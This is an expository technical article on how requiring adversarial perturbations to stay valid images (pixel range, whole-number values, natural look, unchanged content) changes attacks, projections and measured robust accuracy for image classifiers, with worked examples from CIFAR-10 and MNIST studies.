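# Restricting adversarial perturbations to valid images: effects on attacks, defences and measured robustness

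## Adversarial perturbations, allowed sets and the meanings of a valid image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible to people, that causes an image classifier to make a mistake. Attackers compute these perturbations, and research on them nearly always requires the altered image to remain valid. Researchers have used "valid" to mean four different things: the pixel values stay within the permitted range, the pixel values are whole numbers, the image looks natural, or the image still shows the same thing as before. Each meaning rules out different perturbations, so the choice of meaning can change a classifier's reported robustness.

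### From pixels to perturbations

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file format that stores these numbers as 3,072 bytes, with the 1,024 red values first, then the green, then the blue. Each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image is then a point x in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, and the points whose values all lie between 0 and 1 form the pixel box, written [0,1]^d.

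The classifier is a function f that turns this point into one score per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function L measures how bad the scores are, given the correct label y. Anyone who has a neural network's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient is another list of 3,072 numbers, showing how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value.

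Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, already required perturbed images to stay within the valid pixel range. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that made the classifier assign that label to x + r while every pixel of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. This problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network of any significant size, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, using a version of the standard optimisation routine L-BFGS that keeps values within that range. The method succeeded on every network and image they tried. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable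 but about half of them still correctly classified. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) listed the reliability of this box-constrained search among the earlier paper's main findings, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restated the problem and explained that the result must be "still a valid image".

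### The allowed set

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel an image. Most later researchers set a maximum size and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. The allowed set S contains all the perturbed versions of an image that the attacker may submit. It is also called the threat model, though that term can include what the attacker knows about the classifier, as in the survey by Akhtar and Mian (2018), *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

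The usual allowed set starts from an ℓp ball, which contains all points within a distance ε of the original image. The value of p determines how to measure distance. The table gives the three common choices of p with their usual radii for CIFAR-10, and converts each radius into steps of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent.

| Distance | Usual radius ε | Most that one value can change | Change if spread evenly over all 3,072 values |
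|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: the largest change to any value | 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps each |
| ℓ2: the Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 | 127.5 steps | about 2.3 steps each |
| ℓ1: the sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 255 steps | about 1 step each |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the first two radii in its public leaderboard for comparing defences. The third appears in *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021). The ℓ1 ball alone would let a single value change by 12, which is twelve times the whole range. The pixel box limits that change to 255 steps, so the allowed set is the overlap of the ball and the box.

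The attacker's problem is then to maximise L(f(z), y) over all points z in S, where S = {z in [0,1]^d : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε}. Croce and Hein (2020) write it this way in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) writes the ball and a general constraint set C as separate conditions, with the pixel range as an example of C. This form is convenient because C can represent any of the four meanings of "valid".

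The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at the original image or a random point near it, then uses the gradient to take a small step that should raise the loss. It then projects the result onto the allowed set, replacing it with the nearest point in that set. It repeats these two operations a fixed number of times.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used this method for defence, training the classifier on the perturbed images that the attack produced (adversarial training). They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, and the final losses for each image were close together. They concluded that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better. This was too optimistic as a general claim about measuring robustness, for reasons given below.

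### Four meanings of "valid"

The weakest requirement for a valid image is that pixel values stay in range, which an attacker can ensure by clipping, for example. A value of 0.5 meets this requirement but corresponds to 127.5 on the byte scale, which an 8-bit file cannot store. Carlini and Wagner used "valid" in two senses in the same paper. When stating the problem, they called an image valid if its values were between 0 and 1. A few pages later, they required each value to be a whole number from 0 to 255, which they obtained by rounding. The points that meet the second requirement form the pixel grid.

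An image can be stored as an ordinary file and still look like nothing a camera would produce. Suppose an attacker randomly raises or lowers every value of a photograph by exactly eight steps, leaving alone any value that would cross 0 or 255. The result lies on the pixel grid and inside the usual ℓ∞ ball, but the random speckle this adds is not found in photographs. Something similar seems to be true of real attacks. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors can tell AutoAttack's images at radius 8/255 from clean ones almost perfectly, and infers that the benchmark is unrealistically strong. That inference is sound if the attacker does not know about the detector, but an attacker who knows about it can try to fool it too.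 Gilmer, Adams and colleagues recall in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that many published detectors had already been defeated this way.

An image can look natural without preserving the content of the original. If an attacker starts from a photograph of a cat and submits an ordinary photograph of a dog, the submitted image looks natural, but a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct. Gilmer and colleagues treat the two conditions separately. Under their "non-suspicious input" condition, the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input, while a "content-preserving perturbation" must still clearly show what the original showed.

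An image can keep its content without looking natural. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automated copyright filter. Viewers will put up with obvious distortion, such as cropping or footage of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. The four meanings of a valid image are therefore not all nested. The pixel grid lies inside the pixel box, but neither natural appearance nor unchanged content implies the other. Which of those two matters depends on the attacker's goal, and Gilmer and colleagues complain that this goal is missing from most papers on defences.

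The radius of the ball also rests on an implicit assumption that the image's content is unchanged. Croce and colleagues take their radii from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the set. The ball therefore roughly approximates a judgement that only people can make. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it, and Modas calls perceptibility subjective. How often people would still give the perturbed image its original label is an empirical question.

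### True and measured robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier labels every member of the allowed set correctly. The unperturbed image normally belongs to that set, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, compared with 93.6% on unperturbed images.

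For a fixed classifier, shrinking the allowed set, for instance by requiring whole-number pixel values, can raise true robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. If the classifier was right on every version of an image in the larger set, it is also right on every version in the smaller set, which contains nothing new. The classifier may also become robust on other images, because the perturbed versions that fooled it are no longer allowed.

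The published figures do not have to obey this rule, because they are not true robust accuracies. As Croce and colleagues point out, computing the exact value for ℓp balls is NP-hard even with single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. An attack gives only an upper bound, because an image that it fails to break may still be breakable. A certificate, which is a proof that no member of the set changes the classifier's answer, gives a lower bound. The accuracy measured under an attack equals true robust accuracy plus the share of images that the attack could have broken but did not.

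For example, a classifier might be tested on 100 images. Over a large allowed set, it is truly robust on 60 of them, and some allowed perturbation works on each of the other 40. A weak attack finds one for only 25 of those 40, so measured robust accuracy is 75%. Over a smaller set, the classifier is truly robust on 70 images and a strong attack breaks the other 30, so measured robust accuracy is 70%. Anyone comparing the two measurements would conclude that the smaller set is more dangerous, even though true robust accuracy is 70% over the smaller set and 60% over the larger one.

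Counting the strong attack's 30 failures from the smaller set against the large-set figure too partly corrects that figure with little extra work, since every perturbed image in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one. This lowers the figure from 75 to at most 70. If the weak attack's 25 successes include images outside the 30, the figure falls further, though never below 60.

Errors of this size are common in practice. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version that used slightly more computation. For 13 models the drop was more than ten points. One of their experiments isolated the cause, using a CIFAR-10 defence whose computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Projected gradient descent made no progress against it.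 They then divided all the classifier's scores by a constant. This cannot change which score is highest, so the classifier's answers and its true robust accuracy stayed the same. But it gave the attack a usable gradient, and the measured robust accuracy fell.

Even with better attacks, relying on a single one can overestimate robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change a limited number of pixels to any value in range. On two CIFAR-10 models trained against one of these attacks, the gradient-based sPGD, sPGD left 75 to 84% of the images unbroken. Sparse-RS, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that lower the classifier's margin or otherwise improve the attack's objective, left only 35 to 61%. On an ImageNet model the order reversed, with 30.5% unbroken for sPGD and 40.3% for Sparse-RS. Since neither attack is stronger on every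 model, it is safer to run several and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

A validity condition can make an attack's search less effective as well as shrink the allowed set, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Croce and Hein found in 2021 that earlier ℓ1 attacks handled the pixel box only approximately and could not reach parts of the allowed set, so measured robustness was too high. Their correction improved the search without changing the allowed set.

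The rule about smaller sets also assumes that the classifier stays fixed. Retraining it on perturbations from the smaller set produces a different classifier, whose robust accuracy over that set may be higher or lower than the original's.

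## Keeping pixel values in range

The pixel box restricts an attacker most where an image's values are already at the box's limits, because a value of 0 can only rise and a value of 1 can only fall. A direction v, which lists one change per value, is feasible at an image x if x + tv stays inside the box for some positive t. This holds exactly when v lowers no value at 0 and raises no value at 1.

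The signs of these changes matter because many ℓ∞ attacks move every value by the full ε and choose only whether to raise or lower it. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, works this way. An image with d values has 2^d possible sign patterns. Each value at a limit halves the number of feasible patterns, so k such values leave a fraction 2^-k of the total.

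MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of 28 × 28 greyscale images, white on black. If 600 of a digit's 784 values are exactly 0, fewer than one sign pattern in 10^180 is feasible. In a mid-grey photograph with no value at a limit, every pattern is feasible, and if every value also lies at least ε from both limits, the box removes nothing from the ℓ∞ ball. However, counting feasible patterns greatly exaggerates the digit's protection against attack.

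### What the range costs an attacker

The ℓ∞ ball lets each value x_i vary from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, an interval of length 2ε. If x_i lies at a distance s < ε from 0 or 1, restricting values to [0, 1] removes a length ε − s from that interval. If x_i is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average length removed is ∫₀^ε (ε − s) ds = ε²/2 at each end, or ε² in total, which is a fraction ε/2 of the interval. At ε = 8/255, this is 1.6%. Under the same assumption, about 193 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would lie within 8/255 of 0 or 1, and those would lose a quarter of their interval on average.

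The volume of the ball is the product of the interval lengths. If the 3,072 values are independent, the expected share of the volume that remains inside the box is (1 − ε/2)^3072, or about 10^-21. A point drawn at random from the ball would almost never be a valid image.

An attacker who follows the gradient does much better. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a linear score Σ w_i z_i, where the z_i are the values of the perturbed image. Without the box, the best perturbation adds ε wherever the weight w_i is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, for a gain of ε Σ|w_i|. With the box, a value that should rise can rise only by the smaller of ε and 1 − x_i, which averages ε − ε²/2 = ε(1 − ε/2). The same average holds for values that should fall. The expected gain therefore drops by a fraction ε/2, again 1.6%.

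Volume is a poor guide to how strong an attack can be, because it multiplies thousands of factors slightly below 1, whereas the gain is a sum that small losses on a few values barely affect. The volume figure also assumes that pixel values are independent, but neighbouring pixels in real photographs are alike. The average gain requires only that the sign of a weight is unrelated to the value it multiplies. The gain calculation is still informative for neural networks, even though they are not linear. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target class's score changed almost linearly (correlation above 0.9).

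Black pixels reduce the attacker's gain by far more than 1.6%. If the weight on a black pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative, the box blocks the useful change half the time. Suppose that, in the earlier digit with 600 black pixels, the other 184 values are well away from the limits and all weights have the same size. The attacker can then use all 184 of those pixels and, on average, 300 of the black ones, or 484 out of 784. The gain therefore falls by 38%, although the volume shrinks by a factor of more than 10^180.

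Under the ℓ2 distance, the attacker can shift the budget that black pixels can't use to other values. The gain then grows with the square root of the number of usable values, and the loss is only about 21%. Either figure could be too high for a real digit classifier. If an attacker fools it by adding faint strokes to the background, most of the useful changes there increase pixel values, which the range limit still allows.

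### Clipping and its alternatives

Szegedy and colleagues used a range-limited version of L-BFGS, which keeps pixel values within the valid range but limits the attacker to one optimisation routine. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, and compared three ways of enforcing the range.

The simplest method is to clip pixel values after every step, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For an ℓ∞ attack, the ball and the valid pixel range both limit each value separately, so clipping each value to the overlap of the two intervals gives the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ2 attack, projecting onto the ball and then clipping gives an allowed point but may leave part of the radius unused. Suppose the projected step would raise two values by 0.3 and 0.4, which uses the full radius of 0.5, but the first value is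 already 1. After clipping, the change has length 0.4, although the second value could have risen by 0.5. Repeated small steps recover most of the unused radius.

Clipping can also interfere with optimisers that use momentum, where each step follows a running average of recent gradients. Clipping changes the image but not that average, so the optimiser may keep pushing a pixel value against its limit after the gradient has reversed.

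An attacker can instead leave the variables free and clip inside the objective, so that the classifier sees min(max(x + δ, 0), 1), where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation. This avoids interfering with momentum, but a variable may drift well past its limit. Small changes to it then don't affect the classifier's scores, so the derivative of the scores with respect to it is zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that gradient descent can get stuck there, even when bringing the value back into range would help.

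Carlini and Wagner's third method replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimises over u, which can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the result is always in range. They describe this as a smoothed version of clipping inside the objective that avoids clipping's flat regions. However, progress still slows near the limits. The derivative of the pixel value p with respect to u is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.008 at one step above black, so the same small change in u moves a nearly black pixel 64 times less than a mid-grey one. With plain gradient descent, this factor affects both the gradient and the resulting movement, so the nearly black pixel moves about 4,000 times less. Adam's rescaling removes roughly one of the two factors. A pixel that is exactly black would need an infinite u, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the function slightly beyond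 the limits.

They tested all three methods on 1,000 random MNIST cases, with up to 10,000 Adam steps per search. Every attack succeeded with their preferred objective, which measures how far the target class's score is below the highest other score. The table shows the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbations for this objective, where smaller is better.

| Way of staying in range | Easiest target class | Random target class | Hardest target class |
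|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clip inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| tanh substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective produced perturbations 12 to 24% larger than the tanh substitution did, so it would make the classifier look more robust than it is. Clipping after each step did as well as tanh or slightly better, so the problem with momentum seems to have been minor here, even though Adam uses it. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their ℓ2 attack.

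The choice of objective mattered more, with a threefold difference between the best and the worst. It also changed how the three methods compared. When the same gap was measured on the network's output probabilities instead of its raw scores, attacks on random targets succeeded 74% of the time with clipping after each step, 63% with clipping inside the objective and 44% with tanh.

### Solving the linearised problem exactly

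Some fast attacks treat the classifier as linear near the image, calculate the smallest perturbation that would change its answer, and then clip the result to the valid pixel range. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows how to include that range as a constraint in the calculation.

Clipping only after computing a perturbation can make an attack fail even when a valid perturbation would succeed. Suppose an image has two values, 0 and 0.5, the correct class leads its rival by 0.2, and lowering either value reduces the lead by the same amount. If we ignore the valid range, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that removes the lead lowers both values by 0.1. Clipping returns the first value to 0, so half of the lead remains and the attack fails. The smallest valid perturbation instead lowers the second value by 0.2.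 Compared with the perturbation that ignores the range, it is twice as large in ℓ∞ and 41% larger in ℓ2, but the same size in ℓ1.

In general, let v be the gradient of the lead, so that a change δ alters the lead by the sum of v_i δ_i. Hein and Andriushchenko reduce the problem to finding a single number:

- For ℓ2, each value moves by −λv_i or stops at its limit, whichever comes first. The attacker raises λ until the lead is gone.
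- For ℓ∞, every value moves by the same amount t in whichever direction reduces the lead, unless it reaches a limit. The attacker raises t until the lead is gone.
- For ℓ1, the attacker pushes the value with the largest |v_i| all the way to its limit, then the next largest, and so on. The last value moves only as far as necessary.

As λ or t grows, the lead falls linearly, except that the slope changes each time another pixel value reaches its limit. Sorting the points where the slope changes and checking them in order gives the exact answer. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as d log d, which is very short for a CIFAR-10 image.

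The box can also leave the problem without a solution. If the correct class still leads after every value has moved to its most damaging limit, no valid image can make the rival win under the linear model. Without the box, a large enough perturbation can always remove the correct class's lead in a linear classifier, unless the gradient is zero. The linear model only approximates a neural network, so its solution may not change the network's answer. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore run a binary search over how far the lead must fall.

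### The range in current software

Published definitions of the allowed set sometimes omit the pixel range. The RobustBench paper by Croce and colleagues defines the ℓp sets by perturbation size alone, while the range appears in the software. The example in their instructions sets the pixel range to 0 to 1 for the attack library Foolbox. AutoAttack finishes by printing the largest and smallest pixel values in its perturbed images, which are exactly 1 and 0 in the example run.

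Foolbox requires users to specify the pixel range as an argument when they wrap a model. Torchattacks, another library, has no such argument, and its documentation requires input images to lie in [0, 1].

It is easy to apply the pixel range or perturbation radius on the wrong scale because many networks expect normalised inputs. One model in the RobustBench instructions subtracts 0.4914 from each red value and divides the result by 0.2471, which maps black to about −2 and white to about 2. Clipping these normalised values to [0, 1] would raise every original red value below 0.49 to 0.49 and lower every one above 0.74 to 0.74. A radius of 8/255 on the normalised scale would be only about 2/255 on the original scale. RobustBench avoids both errors by placing the normalisation inside the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values. The Foolbox example for ImageNet similarly declares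 a range of 0 to 1 and passes the normalisation separately.

### Wasserstein attacks, where clipping breaks the distance limit

Clipping an adversarial image to the valid pixel range keeps it inside the ℓp ball around the original image. Because the original is in range, clipping an out-of-range value brings it closer to the original value, so the perturbation never grows. This argument fails for distances that do not compare images value by value.

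Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed limiting attacks by Wasserstein distance, which treats brightness as mass that can move between pixels. The distance between two images is the smallest possible total of mass moved times how far it travels when turning one into the other. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of an image's mass by one pixel. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a small change by this measure, although it may change some pixel values by the full range.

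Wong and colleagues defined the distance for images rescaled so that their values add up to 1. Their projection onto the Wasserstein ball keeps every value at or above 0 but sets no upper limit, so mass can pile up on a pixel that is already white. Their code clipped this excess mass. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, object that the clipped image and the original then have different totals, which leaves the distance between them undefined. Rescaling both images to the same total makes the distance defined again, but it may exceed the permitted radius.

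Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, measured how often clipping pushes perturbed images outside the allowed Wasserstein radius. The original attack rarely exceeded the radius, but only because it often used less than half of its budget. When they strengthened the attack and kept the clipping, the images exceeded the radius by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%. They also found that the original definition allowed images to be dimmed freely. Dividing every pixel value by 30 keeps an image in range and leaves its Wasserstein distance from the original at zero, because the distance is computed after rescaling, which cancels the change. This dimming alone made a supposedly robust MNIST classifier misclassify 86% of the test set. Their corrected allowed set therefore has three conditions: a limited Wasserstein distance, unchanged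 total mass, and values between 0 and 1. Projecting onto all three at once raised the attack's running time on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but reusing intermediate results between steps reduced it to 38.

Poor handling of the pixel range explains why the first attack could produce invalid images, but not why it was weak. Hu and colleagues measured the average radius needed to fool a standard MNIST classifier. Replacing the clipping with their projection changed this radius from 0.443 to 0.460. Also taking larger steps, based on the gradient's size as well as its sign, cut it to 0.135.

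Wu and colleagues blame the approximate projection. They took two random lists of 400 numbers, 0.797 apart, and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would give a distance of 0.5, but Wong and colleagues' method gave distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on its settings. So every projection pulled the image too far back towards the original. The two diagnoses are compatible, since larger steps partly make up for this pull.

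Wu and colleagues developed an exact projection onto the Wasserstein ball. Adding the pixel-range constraint slowed the calculation, so they imposed it only once, at the end of the attack. The table shows the accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | MNIST, radius 0.1 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate projection, best setting | 95.2% | 65.6% |
| Exact projection, range ignored | 42.6% | 0.2% |
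| Exact projection, range imposed at the end | 63.4% | 3.4% |

Wu and colleagues corrected the exact attack's images to keep pixel values in range, but not the approximate attack's. The approximate attack was less constrained and still did far worse, so the range limit cannot explain its poorer results.

Imposing the range raised accuracy by about 21 points on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues attribute the large effect on MNIST to its many white pixels, which cannot receive more mass. But the 21 points probably overstate how much the range itself weakens an attack, because the limits were applied only at the end of the search, when no steps were left to recover the strength lost in the correction.

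## Sparse perturbations, where the pixel range matters most

An attacker who changes only a few of an image's values has to change each of them a lot. Suppose changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is just enough to fool a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size. To get the same effect from 31 values, about 1%, the attacker would have to change each by 3.1, about three times the full pixel range of 0 to 1. Real weights differ in size, and a sparse attack can pick the values with the largest weights. Even so, the changes it needs are often large enough to push values below 0 or above 1.

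In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tested ℓ1-DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly solves the linearised problem for the ℓ1 distance without limiting pixel values. Against VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on almost every image while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 of the 50,176 in a 224 × 224 image. Clipping the perturbed images to the valid pixel range reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping at every iteration instead of at the end did not help. Modas and colleagues expect clipping to matter little for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which spread small changes over nearly every pixel.

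Their own attack, SparseFool, takes the range into account while choosing which values to change:

1. It runs the ℓ2 version of DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, and treats the boundary there as flat. The gradient at that point gives each value a weight.
2. It takes the value with the largest weight and changes it by as much as would reach the flat boundary on its own.
3. If that change would leave the pixel range, the value stops at its limit. SparseFool then drops this coordinate from the search and continues with the next largest weight.
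4. Real boundaries curve, so the image may still keep its label when it reaches the flat approximation. In that case SparseFool starts again from the new point.

Steps 2 and 3 fill values in the same order as Hein and Andriushchenko's exact ℓ1 solution to the linearised problem. On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues' attack produced perturbations about 2.4 times sparser than those of JSMA and ran 15.5 times faster. JSMA is an older attack that picks pixels by their influence on the output.

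### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

SparseFool looks for a small perturbation without a fixed radius, whereas projected gradient descent has a fixed radius and must find the nearest point in both the ℓ1 ball and the pixel box after each step. Early ℓ1 versions of projected gradient descent instead projected onto the ball and then clipped to the pixel range, including SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Croce and Hein (2021) showed that this approach leaves part of the allowed perturbation unused.

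Projecting onto an ℓ1 ball and then clipping can waste much of the perturbation budget, as an image with two values shows. Let the original be x = (0.9, 0.2) and the radius be ε = 0.5, and suppose a gradient step proposes u = (1.9, 0.6), which changes the values by 1.0 and 0.4. The projection shrinks every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ just large enough to bring the total down to ε. Here λ = 0.5, which leaves changes of 0.5 and 0 and gives the point (1.4, 0.2). Clipping to [0, 1] turns this into (1.0, 0.2). The attack uses its whole budget of 0.5 to change the first value by 0.1, and the second value is unchanged even though the proposed 0.6 was valid.

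The exact projection never charges for changes that the range forbids. Let r_i be the room that value i has in the proposed direction, which is 1 − x_i if u_i is above x_i and x_i if it is below. Value i then moves towards u_i by

max(0, min(|u_i − x_i| − λ, r_i)).

If these movements total no more than ε when λ = 0, the calculation is finished. Otherwise, λ rises until they total exactly ε. In the example, the rooms are 0.1 and 0.8, so the movements at λ = 0 are 0.1 and 0.4. They total 0.5, which is the whole budget, and the result is (1.0, 0.6). If the step had led to (1.9, 0.9), the exact projection would have reached the same point with λ = 0.3, while the shortcut would have stopped at (1.0, 0.3) and used only 0.2 of the 0.5.

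The sorting method used for the linearised problem also finds λ. It again takes time proportional to d log d, the same order as a standard projection onto the ball alone. Croce and Hein acknowledge that Wang and colleagues derived the form of the solution in 2019 but did not give an algorithm.

Croce and Hein also prove that the shortcut never ends farther from the original image, in ℓ1 distance, than the exact projection. When the ball projection leaves the box, the shortcut usually ends strictly closer. Every allowed point can still be reached, because both procedures leave allowed points unchanged. But the shortcut keeps pulling the attack away from the surface of the ball, where the most damaging points tend to lie. Croce and Hein describe this as hiding part of the allowed set. In a simulation with random images and random gradients, steps that changed fewer than 50 values ended far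 inside the ball under the shortcut and on its surface under the exact projection. SLIDE changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, so it falls in the range where the shortcut does worst.

### The steepest step

The pixel range also changes which step an attacker should take. Let w be the gradient of the loss, so that a small change δ raises the loss by about Σ w_i δ_i. Each unit of ℓ1 budget used on value i raises the loss by at most about |w_i|. Without the pixel range, the attacker should put the whole budget, usually 12, into the value with the largest |w_i|.

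Frank–Wolfe attacks follow this logic, since each step moves towards the point that optimises a linear approximation of the loss. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, a 2025 comparison of such attacks, reports that under an ℓ1 limit they often fool CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing only a few pixels. The ℓ1 radius was 64/255, small enough that a single pixel value could use the whole budget if it could change by that much without leaving the valid range.

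With the box constraint, value i can move only as far as its limit in the direction that raises the loss. The steepest step therefore moves values to their limits in decreasing order of |w_i|, as in the linearised ℓ1 problem, but stops when the budget ε is used up, usually before the last value it changes reaches its limit. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) introduced a Frank–Wolfe attack that moves values to their limits in order of gradient size. Croce and Hein later calculated how many values such a step changes.

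If pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so are the amounts of room they have to move, which average one half. Using up a budget of 12 then takes about 24.67 values on average. This is slightly more than 24 because the last value usually has room left over, about a third of a unit on average, and 2 × (12 + 1/3) is about 24.67. Croce and Hein obtain the same figure from the exact formula, and they find that the expected number exceeds 2ε over a reasonable range of radii. They also prove a looser lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, or 18.5 values at this radius. The number varies between images: a uniformly mid-grey image needs exactly 24 values, but an image containing only pure black and white needs 12, because any value that can move in the useful direction can move by a full unit.

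By a rough calculation, the range reduces the attacker's gain by about 21% here, compared with 1.6% for a linear classifier under ℓ∞. If the 3,072 gradient entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest will be about 3.7 standard deviations in size, and the largest 25 will average about 3.0. Filling values in order therefore achieves roughly 79% of the gain that the impossible one-value step would have given. An attacker who takes the one-value step and clips it afterwards keeps an average change of only 0.5 out of 12, a 96% loss that comes mostly from ignoring the range during the search.

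Steps that change 25 values would make slow progress in the 100 or so iterations that attacks typically run for. Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, therefore starts by changing the 20% of values with the largest gradients, about 614 on CIFAR-10, and applies the exact projection after every step. At regular checkpoints, it sets the number of values per step to two thirds of the number changed in the best image so far. The steps thus become sparser, and by the end they change around 2ε values on average. The step size starts at ε. At each checkpoint, it returns to ε if the steps have become clearly sparser, and otherwise shrinks by a third, down to a minimum of ε/10.

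A stronger variant spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the rest in the ball of radius ε, always within the box. The larger balls make it easier to find a point in a region of high loss, and projecting that point into the ball of radius ε gives the last phase a good start.

### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein combined ℓ1-APGD with two other attacks into an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack and re-evaluated published classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 12. Maini, Wong and Kolter had trained two of these classifiers, MSD and AVG, to resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, and Madaan and colleagues had trained another for the same purpose. Xu and Yang had trained theirs for ℓ∞ robustness. The table lists the original and new robust accuracies, along with results for SLIDE with ten restarts and for five older attacks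 together, where an image counts as broken if any of the five succeeded.

| Model | Originally reported | SLIDE | Five older attacks | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini et al., MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| Maini et al., AVG | 54.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Madaan et al. | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 13.9% | 6.9% | 7.6% |

The pixel box alone does not explain these drops. The five older attacks, including SLIDE, come within half a point of the new ensemble on the first three models and beat it on the fourth, although they used more than twice as much computation. Xu and Yang's figure evidently came from a weak test, since SLIDE alone removes most of it.

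Croce and Hein isolated the effect of the projection in one experiment. They ran Maini and colleagues' attack, SLIDE and both variants of ℓ1-APGD on two models, once with the exact projection and once with the shortcut. The exact projection made the attacks stronger in almost every case. The two older attacks improved only slightly, but ℓ1-APGD improved more, especially on a model trained against ℓ2 attacks.

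In a single run of 100 iterations, SLIDE left the MSD model 53.2% accurate and ℓ1-APGD left it 49.7% accurate. Restarts, a second loss function and the other attacks in the ensemble lowered its accuracy further, to 46.5%. The projection can explain only part of the 3.5-point drop from SLIDE to ℓ1-APGD, because ℓ1-APGD's adaptive steps and larger starting balls also contributed.

The number of values SLIDE changes at each step can greatly affect its success. On one model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it left 14.2% of images unbroken when it changed 1% of the values per step and 59.4% when it changed 10%. The best setting also differed between models, which is a good reason to adapt it during the attack.

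### Whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes

An ℓ1 budget does not force an attacker to concentrate the perturbation. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the ℓ1 budget and the valid pixel range, and added a cap on the change to any single value. The exact projection still works if the limit on each value's change is the smaller of this cap and the value's distance to the range limit.

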